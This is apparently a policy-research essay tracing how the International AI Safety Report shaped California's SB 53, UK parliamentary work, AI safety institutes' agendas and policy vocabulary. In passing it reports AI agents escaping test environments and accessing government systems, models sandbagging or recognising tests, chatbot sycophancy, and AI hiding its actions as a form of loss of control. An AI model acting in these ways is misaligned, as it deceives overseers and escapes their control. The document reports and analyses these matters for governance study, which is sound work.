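The law's thresholds for which companies it covers don't come from the Report either. The law defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 calculations to train, the number in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The working group had advised against using computing power alone. Legislators applied most of the duties only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. The working group was generally sceptical of thresholds based on company size, but had accepted that revenue could be a reasonable way to protect startups.

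### Would California have passed the law anyway?

Several influences other than the Report could explain the content of SB 53. Wiener's press release says that the bill "codifies" voluntary commitments by AI companies, and one of the law's findings says that major developers already write and publish safety frameworks. SB 1047 included safety protocols before the Report's first full edition existed. According to AGORA, Wiener proposed SB 53 on 7 January 2025, three weeks before that edition came out, though legislators heavily amended the bill afterwards.

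Other states were considering similar ideas. In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues noted that policymakers in New York and Illinois were considering bills that would require frontier AI companies to publish safety protocols and undergo annual audits. New York was still weighing the RAISE Act when Newsom signed SB 53, so legislators in the two states were working at the same time and could see each other's bills. Similarities between the two are poor evidence that the Report influenced them, because either state could have copied the other or both could have copied the companies.

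The Office of the Governor of California (2025) called SB 53 "responsive to the recommendations" of the working group. The group's leaders were slightly more reserved, saying the law "moves us towards" the principles they had outlined. The governor had commissioned the advice and the experts had an interest in its success, but the copied findings and the reporting clause support both statements.

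Without the Report, California would probably have passed a law with much the same duties. The working group would have had to write its own survey of AI's risks, and the law's finding about hacking, biological attacks and loss of control would have been worded differently. The Report's international backing may also have spared the working group a long argument about which risks to take seriously, and without that backing the group's advice might have been weaker or later. There is some reason to doubt this, because Rishi Bommasani and Deborah Raji had also worked on the Report and Bengio reviewed the group's draft, so they could have contributed much of the same knowledge in person.

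### Westminster cites MI5

Although the British government commissioned the Report, British politicians often cite other sources instead, even on the risks that the Report covers in most detail.

Britain has no law on frontier AI comparable to California's. Rough (2026) explains in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing, that Labour promised "binding regulation" of the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto but has not introduced it in government. The places to look for citations of the assessments are therefore debates, committee reports and ministers' answers.

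One clear reference to the Report came from outside Parliament. In October 2025, a witness complained to the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the government had no plans to address the risks set out in "their own International AI Safety Report", according to a UK Parliament transcript. This is strategic use, and it depends more on the government's link to the Report than on any particular finding, because it is embarrassing for a government to ignore a document it paid for.

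Three months later, the House of Lords debated whether advanced AI would remain controllable. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative peer, based the question on a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service, about autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control" (Hansard (2026)). The minister who replied also began with MI5, and said its warning was about responsibility, not "science fiction scenarios" (Hansard, *AI Systems* (2026)). The Report has a section on loss of control, and a new edition was less than four weeks away.

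A politician would understandably rather cite MI5 than the Report, because everyone in Parliament knows what MI5 is and a sentence from its director-general makes the risk a matter of national security. Some of MI5's thinking may have come from the Report. The AI Security Institute works with the national security community, so the Report's account of loss of control could have reached the Lords through the Institute and MI5 without anyone naming the Report. But MI5 had many other sources, including its own, and the speeches give no reason to prefer this explanation.

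Ministers had an even more natural opportunity to cite the assessment on 20 February 2026, seventeen days after its second full edition came out. An MP asked how the government had assessed the adequacy of "current risk modelling for frontier AI systems". Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, began his answer by describing the work of the AI Security Institute, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That was reasonable, since the question was about what the department had done, but it also suggests that a government with its own testing body has less need to cite an international review.

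### Committees responded to incidents

MPs became much more interested in AI safety in the second half of 2026, and the immediate cause was the behaviour of AI systems. In September, the chair of the Commons science committee wrote to Narayan, by then the minister for AI. The letter, House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), starts with the July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped their test limits, and asks about new legal requirements. It does not cite an assessment, and the UN Panel's brief on the incident came out more than two weeks after the letter.

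Ten days after the letter, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called for an AI bill and a new regulator. The committee names no assessment in its summary or introduction, although a witness had brought up the Report. It takes its definition of AI from the House of Commons Library. Its main concerns are discrimination, privacy and the lack of remedies for people whom AI harms. By then the Report's latest edition (2026) had dropped bias and privacy, so it had little to offer on two of these three subjects.

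Rough's briefing for the Commons Library is aimed at the readers the Report is supposed to reach. Its web summary mentions the international summits, the AI Security Institute and the break-in at Hugging Face, but no assessment. As evidence that experts disagree about AI's risks, the summary links to a paper from the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity. The Report would have been an obvious alternative, since recording such disagreements is one of its main purposes.

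The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made the most ambitious proposals in *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026. The committee identifies ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety. It wants ministers to have powers to access models and halt their deployment, and developers to report incidents and produce evidence of safety before release. It also suggests a general duty on developers to prevent harm.

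The footnotes to its first three paragraphs cite oral evidence, government and OECD figures on the economy, and MI5's October 2026 threat update. For the claim that frontier AI is advancing faster than people's ability to manage its risks, the committee cites only its own witnesses. The summary describes agents that broke out of test environments and accessed government systems. It names no assessment either, but it has no footnotes, so that omission means very little.

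The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) also points to events as the reason for the inquiry, mentioning whistleblowers, resignations by safety experts and warnings from security officials. The inquiry opened on 13 October with former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, who told MPs that they had left over safety concerns. Representatives of four AI companies answered them the same day, followed by officials and the AI Security Institute. The committee ordered the printing of its conclusions four weeks later, and MPs working at that speed will mostly use what they have just heard.

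Several of the ten gaps are subjects that SB 53 also covers, such as incident reporting, whistleblowers and the use of models inside the companies that build them. This overlap with California's law makes it more plausible that both sets of legislators drew on proposals that campaigners, researchers and companies had been discussing for years. If the committee had cited the Report prominently, someone might well have credited the Report with the list.

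Indirect influence is still possible. The AI Security Institute's staff may have repeated the Report's findings to MPs, and the witnesses may have read the Report. A researcher could test this by comparing the transcripts with the Report, much as one can trace the phrase in SB 53 through Wiener's statement.

The committee is also collecting evidence on a global convention on AI safety, which it wants the UK to pursue during its G20 presidency in 2027. Joint assessments by experts from many countries may be more useful for that than for a debate about British regulators.

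### Australia presents the Report without using it

Australia's government has publicised both full editions. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources has a page that explains the 2025 edition in plain language, names Bronwyn Fox as Australia's representative on the advisory panel, and lists Australian contributors, including the government's temporary AI expert group and the Gradient Institute, a research organisation. The page doesn't connect the Report to any policy, so it counts as a mention, as does the department's page on the 2026 edition. There may also have been process use, since members of the expert group, which advises the government, may have changed their advice because of what they learned from working on the Report.

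### How far up the ladder?

The table ranks each document by how it uses the Report. It ranks SB 53's findings by the wording they share with the Report, because the law does not cite it.

| Document | Is the Report named, and where? | What it supports | Rung |
|---|---|---|---|
| California working group, June 2025 | Yes, throughout the first section | Definition of general AI, risk categories, need for evidence | 4, definition or finding |
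| Assembly committee analysis, July 2025 | Yes, in the synopsis, comments and six footnotes | Acting before the evidence is complete | 3, cited as evidence |
| SB 53, findings | No, but one repeats its list of risks | Concern about catastrophic risks | 4, through the working group |
| SB 53, definitions and main duties | No | Nothing | None visible |
| Human rights committee hearing, October 2025 | Yes, by a witness | Criticism of government inaction | 2, mentioned |
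| Lords debate, opening question and start of reply, January 2026 | No, MI5 instead | Nothing | None visible |
| Human rights committee report, summary and introduction, September 2026 | No | Nothing | None visible |
| Commons Library briefing, web summary, October 2026 | No | Nothing | None visible |
| *Guardrails for growth*, summary and opening paragraphs, November 2026 | No, witnesses, OECD and MI5 instead | Nothing | None visible |
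| Australian government page on the 2025 edition | Yes, it is the subject | Public information | 2, mentioned |

In California, citations of the Report became rarer as the documents got closer to binding law. The working group discussed it for pages, the committee included a few quotations and footnotes, and the legislature did not name it. This pattern matches the chain from assessments to legislation that Bornmann and colleagues proposed for climate science. A reader can trace one phrase along this chain to SB 53, where it states a reason for the law rather than one of its rules.

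California's experts may have cited the Report more than British MPs did because they had more use for it. Newsom had asked for an empirical account of where AI was heading, and the working group had a few months to produce one, so a recent review by 96 experts saved them a great deal of work. British MPs had witnesses to question and a fresh incident to respond to, and their government had its own institute to consult. If this explanation is right, places without such an institute should use the assessments more. Two jurisdictions are too few to establish it, especially as California was an obvious case to study because its experts had cited the Report so often.

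By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions of frontier models and developers to reflect "scientific literature" and accepted international standards. The department could use the Report or the UN Panel's work. If either led to a change in a definition, it would have helped to decide which companies the law covers.

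## Do AI safety institutes set their agendas by the assessments?

AI safety institutes seem well placed to use the Report because their staff can follow the technical detail, they have research budgets, and much of the Report is about what nobody knows yet. They also test models themselves, so they produce the kind of evidence that the Report reviews. When an institute studies the same risks as the Report, either could have influenced the other.

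### The institute that houses the secretariat

The tie between institute and assessment is closest in Britain, where the government planned it. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) announced that the new institute would house the Report's secretariat and that the institute's research would probably inform the Report. The government also expected the Report to "identify areas of research priority". Under this plan, the institute would test models, the Report would weigh the results along with everyone else's, and the institute could then use the Report to decide what to study next.

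The first half of the plan is plausible, since the Report synthesises published research and the institute publishes some of its tests. The AI Security Institute's *Our fourth progress report* (May 2024) announced both the institute's first technical results and the interim Report. The tests, run in April, covered cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and autonomous systems. The institute might have seen drafts of the Report by then, but the government had already listed these subjects in November 2023, when it had only just commissioned Bengio.

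The Report cannot have shaped any of the four headings in the same list of early priorities. The first was "dual-use" capabilities, meaning those that help both legitimate users and criminals, such as skill in biology or hacking. The others were harm to society, the security of AI systems, and loss of control.

The UK government says that neither governments nor industry influenced the content of the 2025 edition. The writers had the final say, but the secretariat organised the review, and Bengio sits on the AI Security Institute's advisory board. Because of these ties, agreement between the institute and the Report is poor evidence that either influenced the other, though the ties don't show that the institute steered the text. The government has said it will provide the secretariat only until countries agree on a long-term international home for it.

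### What the UK agenda took from the Report

The UK's AI Security Institute published a full research agenda on 6 May 2025, according to techUK's *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025). The Report's first full edition had come out three months earlier, so the institute had time to use it, but the institute's *Our Research Agenda* does not name the Report. The agenda covers six areas of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence.

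Most of the six areas continue the priorities of 2023. The main exception is societal resilience, which the institute calls a new activity for 2025. It planned to track risks such as people relying too much on AI, changes in the labour market, and instability when many AI agents interact. The Report had covered jobs a few months earlier, so if it influenced the agenda, it most likely did so here. But ministers had already expressed concern about labour markets in the 2023 paper, which also listed harm to society as a priority.

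The May agenda's omission of bias and privacy is evidence against the Report's influence. Both risks were on the 2023 list and in the Report's January 2025 edition. Between January and May, the government renamed the institute and gave it a stronger focus on security. If the institute had been following the Report, the new edition should have helped keep both risks on the list. The EU's drafters had made a similar cut in March.

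On at least one subject, the institute's plans preceded the Report's findings. It planned to study "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, including cases where the model has detected that it is being tested. It said it was doing so because recent models had shown early signs of this. The Report's finding about models that recognise tests came nine months later, in the 2026 edition.

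The missing citation is weaker evidence than it would be elsewhere, because people who share an institute with the secretariat can learn what the Report contains without reading the published version, and because the institute keeps part of its agenda secret. Still, the agenda cites some research papers by name, and the institute wrote it partly to attract outside researchers and funding. Citing an assessment backed by some 30 governments would have been useful for that purpose.

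The institute says it looks for risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, that the most advanced models make worse, and that a government body is well placed to reduce. It takes advice from the National Cyber Security Centre, the Home Office and law enforcement, among others. It also mentions "international priorities" without saying whose, so these could include the Report's.

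### The network promised to use the Report

Other institutes state their intentions most clearly in their joint texts. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which led to an international network of institutes. The signatories intended to promote shared scientific understanding through assessments such as the Report, "to guide and align our respective policies, where appropriate". This is a much stronger promise than that of the ministers at the same summit, who noted the Report's publication.

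The institutes did not repeat the promise when they launched their network that November. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) affirmed the Seoul text and chose four areas of work: research, testing, guidance, and the inclusion of more countries. Members wanted a common understanding of risks based on their own work and that of "the broader scientific community". That would include the Report, but the statement doesn't name it.

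The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024) sets out six qualities of a good risk assessment, such as being reproducible and leading to action. It credits the Bletchley declaration, the Seoul statement, the OECD, the G7 and the companies' safety commitments. It doesn't mention the one document that governments had commissioned to assess these risks, even though risk assessment is its subject. This may be partly because only the interim version existed at the time.

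The network also tests models jointly. It reported its first exercise at the November launch, according to a fact sheet by NIST (2024), the US standards agency. The Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes a later exercise, which examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Members published that exercise twelve days after the Report's first full edition, so they must have planned it before the edition came out. They had already stressed linguistic diversity in the mission statement.

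The Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes an exercise from July, which the Report had more time to influence. Members tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity risks. But the arrival of AI agent products would explain the choice to test agents without the Report, as it would the passages on agents in the EU's Code of Practice.

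### Where the network gets its topics

In December 2025, the members renamed themselves the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says the name changed because measurement needs to keep pace with the technology and because trust is important for getting people to adopt AI. The UK became the network's coordinator. The government did not mention the Report, even though the same institute now served both the Report and the network.

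The network's recent work fairly clearly originates with CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, rather than with the Report. CAISI hosted the December meeting and said that the members' preliminary consensus reflected many of its own efforts, including draft guidance on automated tests. CAISI has an obvious interest in claiming this, but the network's first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), supports the claim. Members wrote that they had built on existing guidance, "most notably" the US draft.

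They advise outside evaluators on, for example, which questions to use for adjusting a test and which to keep back for the final score. They also tell evaluators to report any sign in a model's output that it has identified the task as a possible test. The Report had highlighted the same problem five months earlier, but the text doesn't mention the Report, and the bibliography of 27 works doesn't list it. This is partly because people writing a manual prefer to cite original research on methods, which the Report only summarises. The members did cite the EU's Code of Practice and blog posts by the UK institute.

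Individual institutes have also taken topics from the network. After the December meeting, members listed open questions in the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. One was how to test a whole AI system rather than just the model inside it. Another was what evaluators should do first when they have little money or time. By July, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Singapore's institute had written about the first question and France's about the second. Canada's institute took a third, which it answers in the Government of Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*

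So a researcher can trace these three posts to a meeting of institutes without using the Report to explain them. This shows only where some shared topics came from. Joint publications are a small part of an institute's work, and the institutes in Canada, Japan or South Korea could use the Report to choose their own research without mentioning it in a network publication.

### The Singapore Consensus

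The clearest case of researchers using the Report to set priorities is a conference document, not an institute's agenda. In April 2025, Singapore brought together more than 100 people from 11 countries to agree on which problems in AI safety most needed research. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue et al., 2025) states that it "builds on" the Report.

They adopted the Report's definition of general-purpose AI and its "defence-in-depth" approach, in which several layers of protection make up for one another's failures. They sorted research into three groups: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. They linked to the Report where a group corresponds to part of it. They also repeated the evidence dilemma and listed techniques from the Report for assessing risks that have not yet caused harm, some of which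 are already common in nuclear safety.

Song and colleagues also turned findings into research priorities, which the Report had avoided doing. For example, they quote the Report's statement that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. They conclude from this that researchers need better ways to assess the risk, and suggest estimating the chance that each of the most promising methods of control will work.

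This is the fourth rung on the ladder of uptake, because they adopted the Report's concepts as their own. It's less clear how much the Report affected the priorities. Song and colleagues name 13 other sources of research proposals, including the UK institute, NIST, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A conference using only those sources would probably have chosen many of the same problems, although it might have arranged them differently.

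The Consensus was also, to some extent, a follow-up by the Report's own team. Bengio helped to plan it, one of its writing coordinators also worked on the Report, and the Singapore Conference on AI's *Freya Hempleman* (2025) page identifies one contributor as a member of the Report's secretariat.

A second version, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), followed in July 2026 and describes itself as an "agenda-focused complement" to the Report. It cites the Report's 2026 edition on models that recognise when they are being tested, and makes it a priority to develop tests that still work on such models. But it also cites the outside testers who had run into the problem, so the priority could have come from their work rather than from the Report.

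Their largest change was to make societal resilience a fourth group of research. They attribute this to a growing number of incidents in which AI malfunctioned or people misused it, rather than to the Report. Resilience was already a smaller topic in the 2025 version, and the UK institute had made it a research area in May 2025.

The Consensus could bring the Report's ideas to institutes, since staff from the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes and the EU AI Office contributed to both versions. That hasn't visibly happened yet, even in Singapore, the host country. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's page on *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also presents a test it ran with South Korea's institute. They gave AI agents 12 realistic tasks and found that an agent could complete a task correctly and still mishandle private data. But the network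 had chosen leaks by agents as a subject by July 2025, a year before the second Consensus.

### Has anyone funded a gap that the Report named?

The table compares the documents by what their authors could have read at the time.

| Document | Date | Latest from the Report | Is the Report named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute's founding paper | November 2023 | Nothing | Yes, as a planned project |
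| Seoul Statement of Intent | May 2024 | Interim version | Yes, as a guide for policy |
| Network's two founding statements | November 2024 | Interim version | No |
| Singapore Consensus | Conference in April 2025 | First full edition | Yes, for its definition, structure and findings |
| UK research agenda | May 2025 | First full edition | No |
| Network's change of name | December 2025 | Second Key Update | No |
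| Network's guidance on tests | July 2026 | Second full edition | No |
| Second Singapore Consensus | July 2026 | Second full edition | Yes, for its definition and evidence |

Funding decisions would be better evidence of influence than any of these documents. Suppose the Report finds that nobody knows how to test a model that can tell when it is being tested, at a time when no institute has a budget for the problem. Six months later, an institute invites research proposals on it, describes the gap as the Report did, and awards £5 million. If internal notes showed that staff had chosen the topic after reading the Report, this would be a clear case of instrumental use.

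There is no known case of an AI safety institute setting its agenda by one of the assessments. The network of institutes launched with more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, such as AI-generated images, two months before the first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report*. The UK institute's work on sandbagging came before the finding in the 2026 edition that would best justify it. The report's second Key Update (2025) partly covered remaining gaps in safeguards, but no public grant is known to have resulted from it.

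Bengio and colleagues hope that the 2026 Consensus will inform research funding, but it is only five months old, so some grants may still be on the way. The UK institute is a good place to look for an effect, because it funds outside research and publishes lists of problems it wants others to solve. If a problem first appeared on such a list after the Report described it, and the institute had not already been studying it, that would be the first real sign that the second half of the 2023 plan was working.

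## Have the assessments changed the terms in which policymakers discuss AI?

California's legislators did not name the Report in SB 53, but one of their findings repeats its wording. Such borrowing may matter more than citation, because a concept can affect for years which questions officials ask, while a citation supports one claim in one document. For example, a ministry that sets out to regulate "frontier AI" will look for a threshold that identifies the few most capable models. If it regulates "general-purpose AI" instead, it will start from how many different things a model can do, and will probably cover more companies.

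To trace a term, a researcher first looks for its earliest use, because an assessment cannot have introduced a word that was already common. The researcher then looks for other words people could have chosen, and finally checks who adopted the term. If Bengio uses a phrase from the Report, that is no evidence of influence, but it is some evidence if a legislator's staff start using the phrase with no earlier reason to. An assessment may have coined the term, standardised it by getting people to agree on a word or a meaning, or merely repeated it.

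| Term | Earlier use | Rivals | What the Report's writers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Evidence dilemma" | None known in AI policy before January 2025 | Older names for the same problem | Apparently coined the phrase, but not the idea |
| Malicious use, malfunctions, systemic risks | A similar division in a UK paper for Bletchley, 2023 | Lists by topic or sector | Reworded it and standardised it within the Report |
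| "General-purpose AI" | Drafts of the EU's AI Act, 2022 | "Frontier AI", "foundation models" | Repeated it |
| "Loss of control" | The same UK paper; the worry is decades older | "Loss of human oversight" | Repeated it and added a definition |

### The evidence dilemma

The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* puts "evidence dilemma" in quotation marks and explains it, as people usually do with a term they have just introduced. The phrase does not appear in the highlights of the interim version, Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues' *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024).

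The dilemma of whether to act early or wait for evidence arises because AI's capabilities sometimes improve suddenly. The use of AI to cheat on academic work, for example, went from negligible to widespread within a year. The faster a risk can appear, the more a government gains by preparing for it, but until the risk appears there is little evidence that preparing is worthwhile.

In 1980 David Collingridge, who studied the control of technology, argued that a technology is easy to change while its effects are hard to foresee, and hard to change once they are obvious. The Report calls this problem the "evidence dilemma", a name that implies the cause is missing evidence and so suggests that governments should collect some, as California's working group concluded.

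The phrase "evidence dilemma" became more prominent over time but lost part of its meaning. In January 2025 it was one of several key findings, and in the 2026 edition, helping policymakers through the dilemma was the aim of the whole Report. In July 2026 the UN Panel adopted the term in its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), citing the Report. But the Panel's executive summary describes only half of the dilemma, which is that policymakers need evidence to make decisions and it might come too late. The summary omits the danger of acting early and getting it wrong. A later chapter comes closer to including it, with a reference to making decisions on "insufficient scientific grounding". The Panel's web page for the report also uses "evidence challenge" instead of "evidence dilemma".

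Someone who wants to wait for better evidence could quote the 2025 wording but would find much less to quote in the Panel's summary.

The Panel's citation shows where it got the phrase. It is weaker evidence that the phrase spread on its merits, since Bengio chairs one body and co-chairs the other, and at least four more of the Panel's 40 members had worked on the 2025 edition. Better examples are the staff of the California Assembly committee, who retrospectively applied the term to Newsom's 2024 veto message, and the lawyers at Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, who explained the dilemma to companies' in-house counsel. However, both groups were consulting the Report when they wrote. The phrase does not seem to have appeared in a law or a summit declaration.

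### Three kinds of risk

The Report sorts risks by their cause: people using AI to do harm (malicious use), AI systems doing harm that nobody intended (malfunctions), and harm from the widespread use of AI rather than from any one system (systemic risks). The May 2024 edition (Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues) already used these headings, and both later editions kept them. The Report probably adapted them from a similar division in the UK government's 2023 paper for the Bletchley summit.

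The report's headings have changed less than the risks listed under them. According to Inside Privacy, the 2026 report dropped privacy, copyright and the environment from systemic risks, which then covered jobs, human autonomy and AI companions. Some risks also fit poorly under their headings. The report put loss of control under malfunctions, but its 2025 edition also described people deliberately designing or instructing a system to escape control, which looks more like malicious use.

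Outside the Report, the categories have had limited success. California's working group adopted all three, and two of them reached SB 53. The EU's Code of Practice arranges its list differently. The UN Panel organised its findings into seven domains, including the economy, human rights and child safety, although several of its members had worked on the Report. Its chapter on security uses a different set of three categories: AI can enable harmful operations, become a target of attack, or amplify existing threats.

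The Panel had a good reason not to adopt the Report's categories of harm, because its mandate includes AI's benefits and those categories have no place for a tool that forecasts droughts. The Panel's domains are also closer to the way governments divide work between ministries. The parties to the New Delhi declaration avoided the word "risk" altogether, so they had no use for any way of sorting risks.

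### General-purpose or frontier?

EU legislators were using "general-purpose AI" in drafts of the AI Act more than a year before the Bletchley summit. The UK government preferred "frontier AI", which it used in the title of its 2023 paper on safety processes. The Report uses the EU's term, even though the UK commissioned the Report. Its 2025 glossary describes frontier AI as "a term sometimes used" for particularly capable AI, and suggests reading it as particularly capable general-purpose AI.

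In a joint foreword to the same edition, ministers from two of its sponsors, Peter Kyle of Britain and Clara Chappaz of France, write about "frontier AI" and never use the assessment's own term, "general-purpose AI".

"General-purpose" describes how many things a model can do. The Report counts even AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose because it can do many distinct tasks within structural biology. "Frontier" describes how a model compares with the best ones of the day, so a model can lose that label when better ones are released. Legislators who want to regulate only a handful of companies need a comparison like this, whatever they call it. The EU added one by setting a computing threshold for models with systemic risk.

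The Report may have made "general-purpose AI" more familiar outside Europe, but EU law is a better explanation for the term's spread. California's experts, Bommasani and colleagues, built on the Report but kept "frontier AI" in their title, and SB 53 regulates "frontier models". The United Nations text uses "general-purpose AI", "frontier" and "foundation models", sometimes on the same page. The lawyers at Inside Privacy used the Report's term but shortened it to "GPAI", an abbreviation familiar from the EU's rules. They also advise companies on the AI Act, so they would have known the term without the Report.

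### Loss of control

The 2025 edition traces worries about losing control of AI to the pioneers Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. The phrase "loss of control" was also in the UK's 2023 paper, before any edition of the Report was published. The Report added a definition of a loss-of-control scenario, in which AI systems escape everyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. The loss is passive if people hand over decisions and stop checking them, perhaps because the systems are too fast or too complex to follow, and active if the systems themselves undermine control, for example by hiding what they are doing. The Report noted that researchers had no standard terminology for these distinctions.

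By this definition, AI agents that break out of a test have not caused a loss of control if someone can still shut them down. The UN Panel's preliminary report gives no definition in its passage on loss of control. It warns of "losing control of one or more AI agents", which could mean anything from a brief nuisance to a catastrophe. The title of the Panel's September brief on the Hugging Face break-in uses more careful wording, referring to "risk factors" for loss of control.

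Judgments about the risk have changed more than the term for it. In January 2025 the Report called these scenarios hypothetical and found a broad consensus that existing AI lacked the capabilities they would require. By July 2026 the Panel was writing that the risk grows significantly as people give AI agents more autonomy, and that existing oversight could not manage it adequately. More capable agents and new evidence of deception explain this change better than the Report's vocabulary does.

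One change of wording in the EU may reflect the Report's influence. The Code's drafters went from "loss of human oversight" back to "loss of control" in the first draft they published after the Report's 2025 edition. But they had used "loss of control" before that edition came out, so they could have returned to it without the Report's influence.

### "Systemic risk" means at least two things

The Report uses "systemic risk" for broad societal risks "beyond the capabilities of individual models", which is nearly the opposite of the term's meaning in the AI Act. A note in the 2025 edition warns that the Report's meaning is "not identical" to the Act's.

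| Text | What "systemic risk" covers | AI-assisted biological attack? | Job losses from widespread use of AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Large-scale risks specific to the most capable models | Yes | Not among the risks every signatory of the Code must assess |
| Report, 2025 | Broad effects of widespread use | No, it is malicious use | Yes |
| UN Panel, 2026 | Undefined; applied to interacting AI agents and to flattery by chatbots | Unclear | Unclear |

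The International AI Safety Report took the term "general-purpose AI" from the debate over the EU AI Act but used "systemic risk" in a different sense from the Act. It could have avoided this mismatch, since EU negotiators agreed on the Act five months before the interim version came out, and an EU official sat on the advisory panel that commented on the Report. The Report's meaning may come from finance, where "systemic risk" usually means that one failure can bring down a whole system. One of the risks it puts in this category is that hospitals or banks might all depend on the same few AI models.

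People who have to work with both texts are the most likely to be confused. A warning in the middle of a long report is easily lost in a summary. Inside Privacy explains the term to in-house lawyers as the Report uses it, without mentioning that the same two words help determine whether a company has extra legal duties under the AI Act.

Some people hoped the UN Panel would resolve such problems. In May 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested that one of the Panel's working groups produce "an agreed-upon definition of risk". The preliminary report does not contain one, though its authors had only about five months to write it.

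### Do the definitions hide the people who make AI?

Agreeing on terms has political effects, since the name for a problem often implies who should solve it. The Report listed bias as a malfunction, which suggests that engineers should fix it, whereas "discrimination" would have suggested that courts should address it.

The choice of topics raises a similar difficulty. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel on AI’s Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* points out that the Panel's emphases match the research interests of some prominent members, though it does not question their integrity. The Panel did not explain how it ranked its topics, so readers cannot tell whether a topic is prominent because of its importance or because of members' research interests.

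*How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) compares four official definitions of AI and argues that human developers gradually disappear from them.

| | OECD, 2019 | OECD, 2023 | EU AI Act, 2024 | UN Panel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What AI is | A "machine-based system" | A "machine-based system" | A "machine-based system" | "Machine systems" |
| Objectives | "Human-defined" | "Explicit or implicit" | "Explicit or implicit" | Not mentioned |
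| Autonomy | Systems are "designed to operate" with it | Systems "vary" in it | Systems are "designed to operate" with it | Systems have "varying degrees" of it |
| What systems do | Make predictions, recommendations or decisions | Infer how to generate outputs | Infer how to generate outputs | "Perceive, learn and act", and infer how to generate outputs |

Salvaggio, who researches AI and the humanities at the University of Cambridge, calls the result "the system from nowhere". If AI seems to act by itself, policymakers will ask what it might do next, when they should ask who built it that way and why. For example, the Panel writes that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", a habit of flattering users, to prolong conversations. Salvaggio replies that companies strengthened this tendency by training the chatbots on human feedback, and that executives then decided to release them.

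Salvaggio is right that the Panel's definition mentions neither designers nor objectives. The supposed trend towards such definitions is less convincing. EU legislators restored the word "designed" in 2024, as Salvaggio acknowledges. The compilation *International definitions of AI* includes a definition from a 2020 US act that still refers to "human-defined objectives". A 2023 defence bill reused that definition. In it, AI systems also "perceive" their environments, so a definition can use this verb without leaving people out.

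Salvaggio goes too far in claiming that the people responsible for harm are "effectively absent" from the rest of the United Nations Panel's report. The Panel reports that private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, and that many decisions about training data, safeguards and release therefore "sit inside private firms". It describes AI persuasion as "engineered, not inevitable", and cites evidence that later stages of training can make a model up to 51% more persuasive. It also says that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems. Salvaggio approves of one line, which names design and deployment decisions as the primary drivers of harm, but treats it as an exception. It would be fairer to call the Panel inconsistent, since it tends to hold companies responsible when it discusses markets and persuasion, and to describe machines as independent actors when it discusses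 deception.

Salvaggio also thinks that Bengio's concern with existential risk shaped the definition and crowds out human responsibility. The Report is evidence against this. Under Bengio's chairmanship, the Report gave loss of control its own section in 2025, but one of its key findings was that "AI does not happen to us: choices made by people determine its future". The Report also explained that words like "scheming" do not imply that AI systems think as humans do.

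The best reply to Salvaggio is that a legal definition establishes what a law covers, and other parts establish who is responsible. The AI Act's definition does not identify who sets a system's objectives, but other articles impose duties on the companies that provide AI.

Requiring objectives to be "human-defined" could even help companies escape the law. The Report's 2025 edition describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded an AI system for picking up a coin in a video game. The coin was always in the same place at first, so the system learned to go there. When the coin appeared somewhere else, the system ignored it. No human had defined the objective that the system ended up pursuing. If a commercial product caused harm in this way, the company could argue that the product did not count as AI.

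This reply works less well for the Panel, whose definition comes without any articles assigning duties. Salvaggio worries that countries without their own AI researchers will borrow the definition. Two days after the Panel published it, the Indian news site Onmanorama (2026) had already repeated it word for word in a guide for civil-service exam candidates, some of whom will presumably become officials.

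The Panel's definition of AI did not stop people at the Geneva Dialogue from asking about responsibility. Johnson (2026) reports in *When AI hurts people, who's to blame?* that legal responsibility for harm caused by AI "took centre stage" on the second day, when Panel member Sonia Livingstone presented findings on sexual deepfakes of children. This is weak evidence that the wording is harmless, because the Panel had published it only six days earlier. The Panel could answer much of the objection in its next report by defining AI as systems that people design and train. That definition would still cover systems that learn objectives nobody intended.

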